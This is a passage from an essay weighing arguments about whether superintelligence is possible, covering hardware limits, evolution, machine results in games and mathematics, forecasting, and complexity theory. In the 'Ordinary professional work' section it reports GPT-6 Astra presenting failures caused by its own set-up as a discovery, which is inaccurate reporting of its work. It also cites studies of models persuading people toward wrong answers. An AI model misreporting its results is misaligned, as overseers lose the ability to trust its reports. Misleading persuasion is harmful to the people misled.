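But even that claim weakens the case for superintelligence less than it appears to, because a machine can outperform the brain without being more efficient. Another reader of Cannell's essay compared brains with birds, which fly a long way on very little food. An airliner can be less efficient and still cross the Atlantic much faster, because it carries far more fuel. The brain had to evolve to run on 20 watts, but engineers can connect a machine to a power station. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect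 losses*, Byrnes says he did not think the dispute mattered directly to the risks of AI.

Cannell's 10-megawatt brain would use a million times the power of a human brain, but it would also think a million times as fast, so it would use no more energy per thought. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, it would cost $1,000 an hour to run. It would do 114 years of thinking in that hour, so a year of thought would cost less than $9. The main problem is heat, but the machine could be larger than a human brain, and pumped coolant can carry heat away much faster than it escapes from a bare surface. One commenter calculated that fast-flowing water in pipes with a total cross-section of only 0.01 square metres could remove 400 megawatts.

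The contest also produced a more basic criticism, which applies to many comparisons between brains and computers. An operation at a synapse is not the same kind of thing as a FLOP. A computer that runs at a million FLOP/s can multiply a million pairs of numbers correctly every second. A person may need several minutes to multiply two long numbers by hand, which is less than 0.01 FLOP/s. We don't conclude that the brain is weaker than a pocket calculator, because we care about what people can do with their synapses, not the arithmetic needed to describe them. For the same reason, even if the brain uses every synapse with perfect efficiency, it could still be an inefficient way to prove a theorem.

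### The outer limits

Even a perfect conventional chip might fall far short of what physics allows. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the MIT engineer Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum number of operations a second that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer of any design could perform. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any system to change from one distinguishable state to another, and this time is shorter for systems with more energy. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If all the mass were available as energy, E would be mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the computer could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. This total is the same whether the computer has a few fast components or many slow ones.

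Lloyd also calculated that the machine could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits. It would not be usable as a laptop, because its memory would be a plasma at nearly 600 million degrees and removing its errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the power output of the Sun.

His estimate for ordinary matter is more relevant. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and took part in 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total would be 10⁴⁰ operations a second. That is 10²⁵ times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain and 10¹⁹ times his cautious upper figure. But reading such a machine's memory would be a serious problem. Even 10²³ bits would take more than 3,000 years to read in sequence at a trillion bits a second.

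Lloyd points out that nobody may ever reach these limits. We can't infer from them how good a computer people will build, or whether extra operations would improve a mind. But in the ceiling world the laws of physics kept every mind to roughly the brain's speed, and the laws Lloyd considers allow far higher speeds, so any low ceiling on hardware must come from engineering.

### Copying and editing

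A human expert takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, and nobody can duplicate that person. An organisation with one excellent digital engineer could copy it onto a spare machine. Copying a brain's worth of memory, 10¹⁵ bits, over a 400-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 42 minutes.

Copying matters even more because training a system takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Anyone with enough hardware to train a system in a reasonable time can therefore usually run a great many copies.

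Bostrom adds that digital minds could share memories directly, so the other copies would not have to study what one had learned. Designers could also edit these minds. People have found a few tricks for improving their own minds, such as memorising a list by imagining each item at a different place along a familiar route, but designers could give a program more memory. They could test a change on one copy, delete that copy if it got worse, and, unlike a teacher or surgeon, repeat the experiment thousands of times from exactly the same starting point.

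However, the ability to change any number in a network helps only if one knows which to change, and most random changes would do harm. The advantage of copying would also largely disappear if human-level intelligence needed the kind of "mortal" hardware that Hinton describes.

### Can software be intelligent on its own?

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), the AI researcher Michael Timothy Bennett objects to the idea that a mind is software we can move to better hardware. He calls this idea "computational dualism" because it resembles Descartes's separation of mind and body. A program does nothing until a machine interprets it, and the same string of bits might play chess on one machine and crash another. He therefore concludes that claims about how intelligent software is, apart from any hardware, have no objective meaning.

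Bennett's main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes predictions by favouring the shortest programs that fit its experience. Researchers first thought that no agent could do better overall. But a later analysis showed that this supposed optimality depends on the choice of reference machine, as scores on Legg and Hutter's measure do. Bennett writes the general point as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the machine that interprets it and f₃ is the world in which it pursues its goals. We can observe how well the whole combination performs, but the software has no performance apart from the machine and the world.

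This is a good reason to be careful with phrases like "a superintelligent program", but not to doubt that machines could be superior to people, because we can compare whole systems. If a program running on a particular data centre designs better drugs than any human team with the same equipment, the comparison is as objective as any between two people. The resource route does not require us to rank software by itself either, because we keep f₁ fixed, improve f₂, and check whether the combination achieves more.

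A program on new hardware is in a sense no longer the same mind, as Bennett might answer, but this doesn't matter to anyone who wants the drugs. Copying requires only that two computers with identical hardware, down to the value of every bit, have identical software, which Bennett also accepts.

His own theory sets upper bounds on intelligent behaviour. He thinks the part of the world in which a mind operates, such as its body or its computer, limits what the mind can learn, and he expects artificial general intelligence to be "safer, but more limited" than many people have supposed. But he doesn't show that humans are close to these bounds. If bodies and circuits limit learning, better ones should help, and machines can replace theirs more freely than people can.

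### What better hardware provides

If the machine premise is true, hardware can run a human-level program faster, give it more memory and components, or run more copies of it.

The case for more copies is the strongest, since even Cannell makes it. He estimated from 2021 chips that if we knew how the brain learns, we could train a brain-sized model for about a million dollars and run a thousand copies on a thousand chips, each using less than a kilowatt. At a kilowatt each, a 100-megawatt data centre could run 100,000 such minds at about human speed. Working around the clock, they would be equivalent to more than 400,000 full-time workers. If engineers ever matched the brain's 20 watts, the same data centre could run five million.

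The case for speed is less certain. Nothing in physics prevents a brain-sized network from running thousands of times faster than a brain, but this would be hard on current chips because they spend so much time moving data. The benefits of scale are the hardest to predict. Engineers can easily give a program a hundred times as much memory, but a program that works like a human mind might not be able to use it.

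More thinking also helps only if a mind can find out when it is wrong. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews research showing that people need practice with good feedback to become experts. Chess masters and weather forecasters get plenty of it, but stockbrokers and clinical psychologists get much less, and experienced practitioners in fields like theirs are often little better than novices. Faster thinking does not shorten the wait for feedback or speed up experiments, but more copies can collect more feedback at once. For example, a thousand copies of a doctor could treat a thousand patients and pool what they learned.

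## Is human intelligence near the highest level possible?

Better hardware helps a mind only as far as its way of thinking can use it. Superintelligence could also come from a better way of thinking, but only if evolution has not already brought the best human minds to the limit. Nobody can directly measure how far below the limit they are, so the arguments rely on how the brain evolved and on what machines have already done.

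### What held evolution back

In his second exchange with Pinker, Aaronson listed three things that kept the human brain small: the width of the birth canal, the need to move about, and a tight energy budget. He added that evolution did not optimise the brain for algebraic number theory, or for anything else that didn't help our ancestors survive, so he saw no reason to think it got anywhere near the physical limits. Chalmers had reached the same conclusion from the vast number of possible minds. Aaronson's argument is more useful because he names particular obstacles, and we can check whether a machine would face them.

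Energy is the clearest case. A brain that uses 20 watts burns about 410 kilocalories a day, roughly a quarter of what an adult needs at rest. Twice as much brain tissue would have required our ancestors to find another 410 kilocalories every day, even during famines. Today two bowls of rice would supply that, and a machine can draw 20 watts all day for about five cents. Evolution may therefore have selected against many improvements that would be well worth having now.

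The birth canal is a weaker constraint on brain size than it seems, since a child's brain more than triples in size after birth. Holly Dunsworth and colleagues (2012), in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality*, argued that pregnancy ends when it does mainly because the mother's metabolism cannot support a larger fetus. Both limits come from pregnancy and birth, so neither applies to machines.

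Because the brain evolved for ancestral tasks, its limits in abstract reasoning may come more from its design than its size. In the Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander notes that the brain handles very complicated mathematics whenever someone catches a ball, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. He compares this to a child whose gaming computer has been locked to run only Minecraft. She builds a calculator out of the game's blocks and gets a couple of operations a second from a machine capable of billions. If people do abstract reasoning in a similarly roundabout way, a mind designed for it could do far better with the same resources. There should be less room for improvement in seeing, walking or reading a face, because natural selection worked on those abilities directly and for much longer.

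In his 2014 book, Bostrom also suggests that we are probably the stupidest species that could have started a technological civilisation, since we were the first to do so. The first species to reach the necessary intelligence would usually be only just above that level. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, or some 500 generations, which is very little time for the brain to evolve much further. However, people with brains about as large as ours had already lived for hundreds of thousands of years without farming. Perhaps they were already intelligent enough but lacked a suitable climate or a large enough population. In that case evolution had much more time to increase intelligence beyond the necessary level, and the argument is weaker.

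### Trade-offs

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg (2009) argue that anyone who proposes to enhance human beings, for example by making the brain cleverer, has to explain why evolution didn't already do so. They accept three kinds of explanation: conditions have changed since the brain evolved, evolution was selecting for something other than what we want, or evolution had no way to make the change. If none of these applies, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback.

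We have good reason to doubt that a simple pill could make everyone cleverer without side effects. If more of some brain chemical were purely beneficial, our bodies would probably make more of it already. In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?*, Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig (2011) point out that stimulants tend to help people who perform poorly and can impair those who perform well. An exceptional memory can also have drawbacks. The psychologist Alexander Luria studied Solomon Shereshevsky, who could recall long lists years after hearing them but had trouble following the gist of a story, because each word called up vivid, distracting images.

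A machine can avoid many of these trade-offs. For example, it can keep an exact record in a database and use a separate network to find the gist. Other trade-offs are inherent in the task, so they remain whatever the system is made of. But they are often less rigid than they appear, because they depend on the method used.

Suppose someone is tracking a quantity that rises by 1 unit between readings, with an instrument whose typical error is 10 units. Averaging several readings reduces the noise, but the average lags behind the current value. With n readings, the mean squared error is

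100 ÷ n + ((n − 1) ÷ 2)².

Using one reading gives an error of 100, and averaging twenty gives about 95. Averaging six works best, with an error of about 23, and no tracker that relies on simple averages can do better, however fast it is. But a tracker that fits a straight line through the last hundred readings also estimates the trend, and its error is only about 4. The trade-off that limits the averaging tracker hardly matters for this one. To show that humans are near the highest possible level of intelligence, a critic would need trade-offs that hold for every possible design, and the biological examples don't provide them.

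### Local maxima

Evolution improves a design through small changes, and natural selection usually removes a change that makes things worse, even if it is the first step towards something much better. A species can therefore get stuck at a local maximum, where every small change is harmful although a very different design would be better. In giraffes, for instance, a nerve that controls the voice box runs from the brain down into the chest and back up the neck, a detour of several metres. Giraffes inherited this route from fish-like ancestors with almost no neck, and rerouting the nerve would have required a single large change.

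If evolution is stuck on a local maximum, there are higher peaks elsewhere, which makes the headroom premise more likely to be true. Critics of superintelligence can use this idea to explain why improvements to the human brain may be rare, but the difficulty of reaching a higher peak is a problem for attainability, not headroom.

A better argument for a ceiling is that evolution sometimes reaches the best level physics allows. A rod cell in the human eye can respond to a single photon, and no flash of light can be fainter than that. Selection can therefore produce a nearly perfect component. But animals have been detecting light for more than half a billion years, the target has never changed, and detecting light is far simpler than reasoning. No comparable result exists for abstract thought, which is recent and has never had a fixed target.

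### Extrapolating from Einstein

People often argue that if Einstein was so far above the average person in intelligence, surely something could be as far above Einstein. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, quoted in Slate Star Codex, urges caution because every generation acquires new harmful mutations, some of which impair the brain. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but that doesn't mean adding a part could improve it. If people differ in intelligence mainly because of how many parts of their brains are faulty, the greatest geniuses may simply have brains in good working order.

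The same genetic picture can also suggest that intelligence could go far beyond the current human range. The physicist Stephen Hsu calculated that genetic engineering could in principle produce people a hundred standard deviations above average in intelligence. A simple model gives the same figure. Suppose that intelligence depends on 10,000 genetic variants with equal effects, and that each person has an even chance of getting the better version of each. The average person has 5,000 better versions, and the standard deviation is 50. Someone with all 10,000 would be 5,000 ÷ 50 = 100 standard deviations above average. By comparison, the person with the most better versions among the hundred billion or so people who have ever lived would be fewer than seven standard deviations above average.

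The model assumes that the effects keep adding up, which is very doubtful at such extremes. The same arithmetic applied to height, with a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, would give a person nearly nine metres tall, whose heart and bones would fail. The calculation makes it likely that nobody has yet had the best possible human brain, but it can't show how much better that brain would be. Existing machines are better evidence on that question.

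### Chess, Go and draughts

Chess programs improved gradually. Grace found that they took about fifty years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Rating lists now put the strongest programs some 700 points above the highest rating any person has reached. By the standard formula, a player on the wrong side of that gap can expect to score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(700/400)) ≈ 0.017,

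or less than two points in every hundred games. This is only a rough figure, because programs and people rarely play rated games against each other.

Go is more informative about design. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo, which had learned partly from records of human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. The following year a new version, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself and won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. People had studied Go for more than two thousand years without coming close to the highest level possible.

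In draughts, however, the best human play was already close to perfect. Marion Tinsley, the greatest player of the twentieth century, lost only seven games in a 45-year career. In 2007 computer scientists proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. A superintelligence could have beaten Tinsley only occasionally, because he rarely made mistakes. Whether humans are near the highest possible level therefore depends on the task.

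### Mathematics in 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that they solved or made progress on 372 problems, and that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*), so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. About 45 per cent of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof (Xena Project, 2026, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*).

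Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 statement about how sharply waves can focus. The company described the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The models found the proof on 18 October, and by the next day it had been written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension: Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn. Mathematicians had settled the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions only in 2025.

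On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems from Epoch AI, the best system scored about 5 per cent when the set launched in July 2025. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported that the model had scored 97.6 per cent. The problems have known answers, so some mathematician could already solve each of them, but they come from so many specialised fields that no individual mathematician could be expected to solve nearly all of them.

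These results show that human ability to prove theorems is below the highest level possible. Experts had 35 years to prove local smoothing and did not. They might have succeeded eventually, and they can follow the proof now that it exists, so it is not evidence of a kind of thought beyond human understanding. The results also don't show whether a system succeeds by thinking better than people or by trying far more approaches than a person could, but either would be enough to exceed human ability.

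In the search for elliptic curves, machines have so far contributed mostly quantity. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. For example, y² = x³ − 2 has the solution x = 3, y = 5. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, which is another solution in fractions. Repeating constructions of this kind produces infinitely many more solutions, all from a single starting point, so the curve has rank 1. A curve that needs two independent starting points has rank 2, and so on. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

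Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) recounts that Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and that the record rose by only one in the next 18 years. In August 2026, two people at Anthropic announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* reports that Anthropic's model Claude beat mathematicians in days after they had searched for years. Researchers have since found three curves of rank at least 32 after examining roughly 10¹⁹ candidates, which would take a person checking one a second more than twenty times the age of the universe.

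All the new curves come from slicing a particular kind of surface in the right way, a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. One of the searchers, Lewis Combes, told Quanta Magazine that he had half expected a new record every week, advertising some unpublished general method. But there was no sign that any person or computer had one. Current systems' failure to find such a method is a real limit, but it isn't evidence that human intelligence is near the highest level possible, since people haven't found one either.

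### Ordinary professional work

Mathematics suits machines unusually well because a computer can check a proof, so a system can practise on millions of problems and learn immediately whether it was right. Most other work offers fewer examples and less reliable feedback. Pinker made a related point in the exchange with Aaronson when he said that nobody will cure cancer by training a network on half a trillion diseases and their cures.

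Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work, including planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they would apply to a colleague, and a score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models, some newer and some older, met the standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of benchmarks. Models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on first attempts and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

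GPT-6 Astra, the model that had nearly perfected Tier 4, ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. A careful research assistant would have suspected that the set-up caused these failures, but according to Hong and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra presented them as an important discovery about the models' abilities.

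Freelance work shows a similar gap. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real projects, worth $144,000 in total, in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the share of projects on which the best system matched or beat the professional rose from 2.5 to 16.1 per cent within eight months. Claude Fable 5, which achieved the higher figure, is already out of date.

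These studies show that the best models of 2026 are not superintelligent. They are much weaker evidence about whether human intelligence is near the highest level possible, because a machine's failure to match a competent employee doesn't show that nothing could do better than that employee. Before 1997 every chess program lost to the world champion, even though the human level was nowhere near the limit. But if even one machine outperforms humans at a task, that proves humans are not at the limit for that task.

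The failures suggest where further progress may be hardest. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test based on a complex board game, in which systems struggled to improve through experience. Learning from a few attempts and noticing when something has gone wrong are old abilities that help any animal survive. If evolution has refined these abilities the most, machines should have the most trouble surpassing us in them, which seems to be the case.

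### Forecasting and persuasion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most direct case that human performance is close to the limit. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that machines far surpass us at chess but think few real-world tasks are like chess. They argue that in many other tasks, chance accounts for most of the remaining error and people already do about as well as possible. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

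The usual way of scoring forecasts shows how chance can create a ceiling. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Forecasters can reduce only the second part, their own error. Suppose a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning. A forecaster who says 70 per cent has an expected score of 0.21, and one who says 60 per cent has an expected score of 0.22. An error of ten percentage points adds only 0.01, and no amount of intelligence could bring the expected score below 0.21.

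But the 70 per cent chance depends on the evidence available. If it comes from a few polls, a forecaster who also studied thousands of local reports might correctly raise it to 95 per cent for this candidate, and the minimum expected score would fall to about 0.05. People can't read that much before an election. So Narayanan and Kapoor are right that some error is irreducible, but there may be less of it for a mind that can take in more evidence.

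The Forecasting Research Institute, in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), compared models with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of prediction. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25. After an adjustment for question difficulty, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate they would match the superforecasters around the end of 2026, though the institute's estimate ranged from December 2025 to January 2028.

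The prediction allows machines to equal trained people, so they would have to pull clearly ahead to refute it. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be. For forecasting, the institute's figures support only the weaker claim that machines were closing the gap. The figures also can't show how close the superforecasters were to perfection, because nobody knows the lowest possible score on those questions.

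The evidence on persuasion counts more strongly against Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer quiz questions while a persuader argued for a particular answer in a live chat. The persuader was either a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding or a model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The quiz takers followed the model's advice more often than the human persuaders', whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one. Those it misled earned less, so it had persuaded them to act slightly against their own interests.

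However, the human persuaders were not professionals, and giving up a small bonus is very different from handing over one's savings. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, while tailoring messages to the individual made much less difference. The most persuasive models filled their replies with information but were less accurate. Human memory and speed limit people's ability to produce a relevant fact for every objection within seconds. This gives machines an advantage over people in conversation, but not the ability to talk anyone into anything.

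Even where chance keeps the possible advantage small, it can matter if the task comes up often. After a single even-money bet, it would be hard to tell someone with a 55 per cent chance of winning from someone with a 50 per cent chance. Over a thousand independent bets, the first person will win on average a hundred more than they lose, and has less than one chance in a thousand of finishing behind, while the second is equally likely to finish ahead or behind.

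### From one domain to many

If a machine outperforms the best humans at a task, the highest possible level at that task is certainly above the human level, by at least the machine's margin. This doesn't prove that a larger margin is possible, or that the human level can be exceeded at other tasks. AlphaGo Zero conclusively shows that better-than-human play is possible in Go, but it is almost no evidence about medicine.

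Superintelligence requires outperforming humans by a large margin at nearly all the tasks that matter. A collection of specialised programs could do this on separate tasks, but not on a task that requires several abilities at once. In Epoch's pilot experiment, the model could write code and analyse results, but it failed to connect an odd result with a mistake in its own code.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes current models as "jagged", meaning they are expert at many tasks but well behind people in some important areas. He adds that the weaknesses are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors. If these weaknesses came from a general limit on intelligence, we would expect machines to stop near the human level in one domain after another, but in chess, Go and mathematics they passed it without stopping.

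This supports headroom in other domains only to the extent that they are similar. Our ancestors were no more selected for designing drugs or turbines than for proving theorems, so it would be surprising if we were near the ceiling at those tasks. The main difference is that experiments are slower and more expensive than checking a proof, which affects how quickly a machine could learn to surpass us more than how far above us it could get. But there may be much less room above the people who are best at comforting a friend or judging character, because our ancestors' lives depended on such skills for a very long time.

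## Do computationally hard problems cancel the advantage of a stronger mind?

Some critics accept that machines could think better than people, but argue that they would never get far ahead because problems would become harder faster than the machines' abilities grew. Their argument relies on complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size.

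### Growth rates

Suppose a slow computer can perform 10¹² steps in the time available, and a fast one can perform a million times as many. How much more the fast one achieves depends on the task and the method:

- Comparing every record in a list of n records with every other takes about n² steps.
- Multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows, by the usual method, takes about n³ steps.
- Finding some parcels, out of n, that together weigh exactly 100 kilograms takes about 2ⁿ steps if we try every combination, because each parcel is either in or out.

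| Work grows as | Largest n for the slow computer | Largest n for the fast computer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 times larger |
| n³ | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 times larger |
| 2ⁿ | 39 | 59 | 20 more |

The first two gains are the square root and the cube root of a million. In the last row, each extra parcel doubles the work, and 20 doublings multiply it by about a million. Another million-fold increase in speed would add only 20 more parcels.

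### P, NP and NP-hard problems

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input's length, n, such as n² or n³. A method that took n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps would qualify but be useless. However, Aaronson (2017) notes in *P ?= NP* that such cases are rare, and that most problems in P that people care about need no more than about n³ steps.

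NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly *check* a proposed solution. It can check a choice of parcels just by adding up their weights. Lance Fortnow's *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* (2022) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. If someone names the 300, a computer has to check only 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible group.

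Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP problem is whether every problem in NP is also in P. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for solving every problem in NP. The parcel and friendship problems are NP-hard, and so is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start.

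Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no fast method exists for these problems. Aaronson, in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, is almost certain of this, but nobody has proved it. P versus NP is still open and is one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. Quanta Magazine reports that AI agents at OpenAI resolved another of the prize problems, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

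### Naam's argument

The novelist Ramez Naam made the best-known case that computationally hard problems would limit smarter machines in two guest posts on the writer Charlie Stross's blog. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a published debate with Dvorsky, Naam says he is completely convinced that smarter-than-human machines are possible in principle. But he denies that they would race ahead of us, arguing that with NP-hard problems, exponentially more computing power produces something like linear progress. *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears* (Hertling, 2014) was one of the early replies to his posts.

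His main example is computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did when the field began in the 1950s, yet modelling molecules is still difficult. The work grows as n² even for the fastest and least accurate methods, and exponentially for exact quantum-mechanical modelling.

Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* fills in the missing steps of the argument, roughly as follows:

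1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are in difficult complexity classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Agents can solve such problems only when they are small.
3. So the best agent will solve problems only slightly larger than the others can.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards.
5. Slightly larger rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. So an AI that became the best agent would have only small long-term consequences.
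7. If each AI has only small consequences, all AIs together have only small consequences.
8. So intelligent AIs will make only a small difference overall.

The first three steps concern whether a machine could be greatly superior to us, and the others concern how much its superiority would matter. Gwern accepts that the argument is valid, but thinks each of the first five premises is doubtful or false.

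### Typical cases and good approximations

The first premise is misleading because NP-hardness describes a problem's worst cases. If P and NP differ, no fast method solves *every* case of an NP-hard problem exactly, but most real cases are not the worst ones. For example, Bill Cook and his colleagues looked for the shortest walk that visits 49,687 British pubs. The number of possible routes is about 3 followed by 211,761 zeros, but Fortnow reports that they found a route of 63,739,687 metres and proved that no shorter one exists.

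The proof uses an easier version of the problem that drops some rules, for example by allowing several separate loops. The best answer to the easier version can't be longer than the shortest real route, so its length is a lower limit. Putting rules back raises this limit until it equals the length of a route the program has already found.

If an exact answer would take too long to compute, an approximate one is often nearly as useful. Gwern cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that is within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length, which is close enough for a haulage company to use.

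However, Aaronson points out that for many NP problems, such as finding the largest group of mutual friends, no fast method can even get reasonably close to the best answer unless P equals NP. He also thinks our experience is biased, because we don't attempt searches that we know are hopeless. For example, nobody tries to find a ten-megabyte program that reproduces most of Wikipedia, although checking whether a given program did so would be fairly easy.

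Agents can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at navigating, but its owners can put barcodes on the floor to guide it. Gwern's best example is codebreaking. The documents Edward Snowden leaked showed that the US National Security Agency had many ways around encryption that required no mathematical breakthrough. It planted bugs in computers it had intercepted in the post, tapped undersea cables, and obtained keys by court order or theft. The difficulty of the underlying mathematics was often one of the least important factors in whether a message was safe.

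### What a better method is worth

The table supports the third premise less than it seems to, because the fast computer, which handled only 20 more parcels than the slow one, used the same poor method. A better method divides 60 parcels into two groups of 30 and lists the total weight of every combination within each group. It then looks for two totals, one from each list, that add up to 100 kilograms. Each list has about a billion entries, so the whole job takes some tens of billions of steps instead of 10¹⁸. The slow computer can easily do that if it has enough memory, so the better method helps it more than a million-fold increase in speed would.

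The better method's work still grows exponentially, roughly as 2 to the power of n/2. Two agents can therefore both use exponential methods on the same NP-hard problem and still differ greatly in what they can solve.

A machine could surpass us by having more resources or a better design. If it has only more resources, exponential growth in the number of combinations takes away most of its advantage. Dividing the combinations among a million copies of the machine would add the same 20 parcels as making it a million times faster. A machine with a better design loses much less of its advantage, because it may find methods that we have missed.

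When the work grows more slowly with input size, even ordinary engineering makes a large difference. Complexity classes leave out constant factors by design, such as the quality of the code and how well it suits the chip. Gwern notes that these factors can change the running time by several orders of magnitude. If the work grows as n³, a program that runs a thousand times faster can handle inputs ten times larger in the same time. Gwern adds that Naam's second post assumes fixed resources, while a capable agent can often acquire more computers.

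### Small leads and diminishing returns

The fourth premise fails wherever a small advantage decides who wins. An athlete can win a race by a hundredth of a second. Gwern mentions shipping companies, whose profits are only a few per cent of their revenue. If a company with a 3 per cent margin cut its costs by 1.5 per cent, its profit would rise by about half.

Small advantages can also accumulate, which is Gwern's objection to the fifth premise. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it. One team gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and another 99.9 per cent. Someone who watched both teams for a day might hardly notice the difference, but the first will complete about one such project in 23,000 and the second more than one in three.

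Naam was most concerned about diminishing returns in designing minds. He supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind might grow as the square of its intelligence. On that assumption, he calculated that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only an AI 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the AI could do better by copying itself.

Naam's second post has a more careful model, in which "intelligence" means the ability to do AI research and a designer of intelligence 1 can create a machine of intelligence 2. If the difficulty of designing a machine grows as the square of its intelligence, and each designer can do work in proportion to its own intelligence, successive machines score 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and never pass 4, so there is no runaway growth. But the later machines would still be nearly four times as good at AI research as the people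 who started the process. Naam acknowledges that the model leaves out hardware improvements. If the computing budget doubled with each generation after the first, the scores would be 2, 4, 8 and so on. How hard it is to design minds matters more to whether anyone could build a superintelligence than to whether one is possible.

Evolution provides another example of diminishing returns. Gwern observes that a person has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat, and doubts that each extra neuron contributed as much as the one before. Even so, with those extra neurons our species went from hunting animals to landing on the Moon.

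### Hardness limits brains too

Aaronson points out that if P and NP are different, no classical digital computer can solve every NP problem quickly, and he says this limit plausibly applies to human brains too. P versus NP therefore has no bearing on the *difference* between humans and machines. To surpass us, he argues, machines would only need better heuristics, or rules of thumb, than the imperfect ones evolution gave us, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

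Heuristics often succeed in mathematics, even though finding proofs is hard in general. Finding a proof of limited length in a formal system is an NP problem, since a computer can quickly check each line. If P and NP differ, no fast method finds every such proof. Mathematicians have still found many proofs, and OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture. Neither needed a method that works for every statement, because the statements that interest mathematicians are connected to things they already understand.

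The technologist Nathan Myhrvold has argued that some mathematical problems are so complicated that they will always challenge computers, so people who can work on them need never be out of work. He contrasted them with chess and Go, at which machines already excelled. But Gwern points out that these games are hard in the same way. Fortnow explains that working out who wins such games when the board can be any size is probably even harder than the problems in NP, so a proof that P equals NP would not by itself provide a perfect chess program. But programs don't need to play perfectly to beat every human. Strictly speaking, complexity theory doesn't apply to a single board of fixed size, which is another reason not to infer much from it about who will win a particular contest.

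### Matrix multiplication

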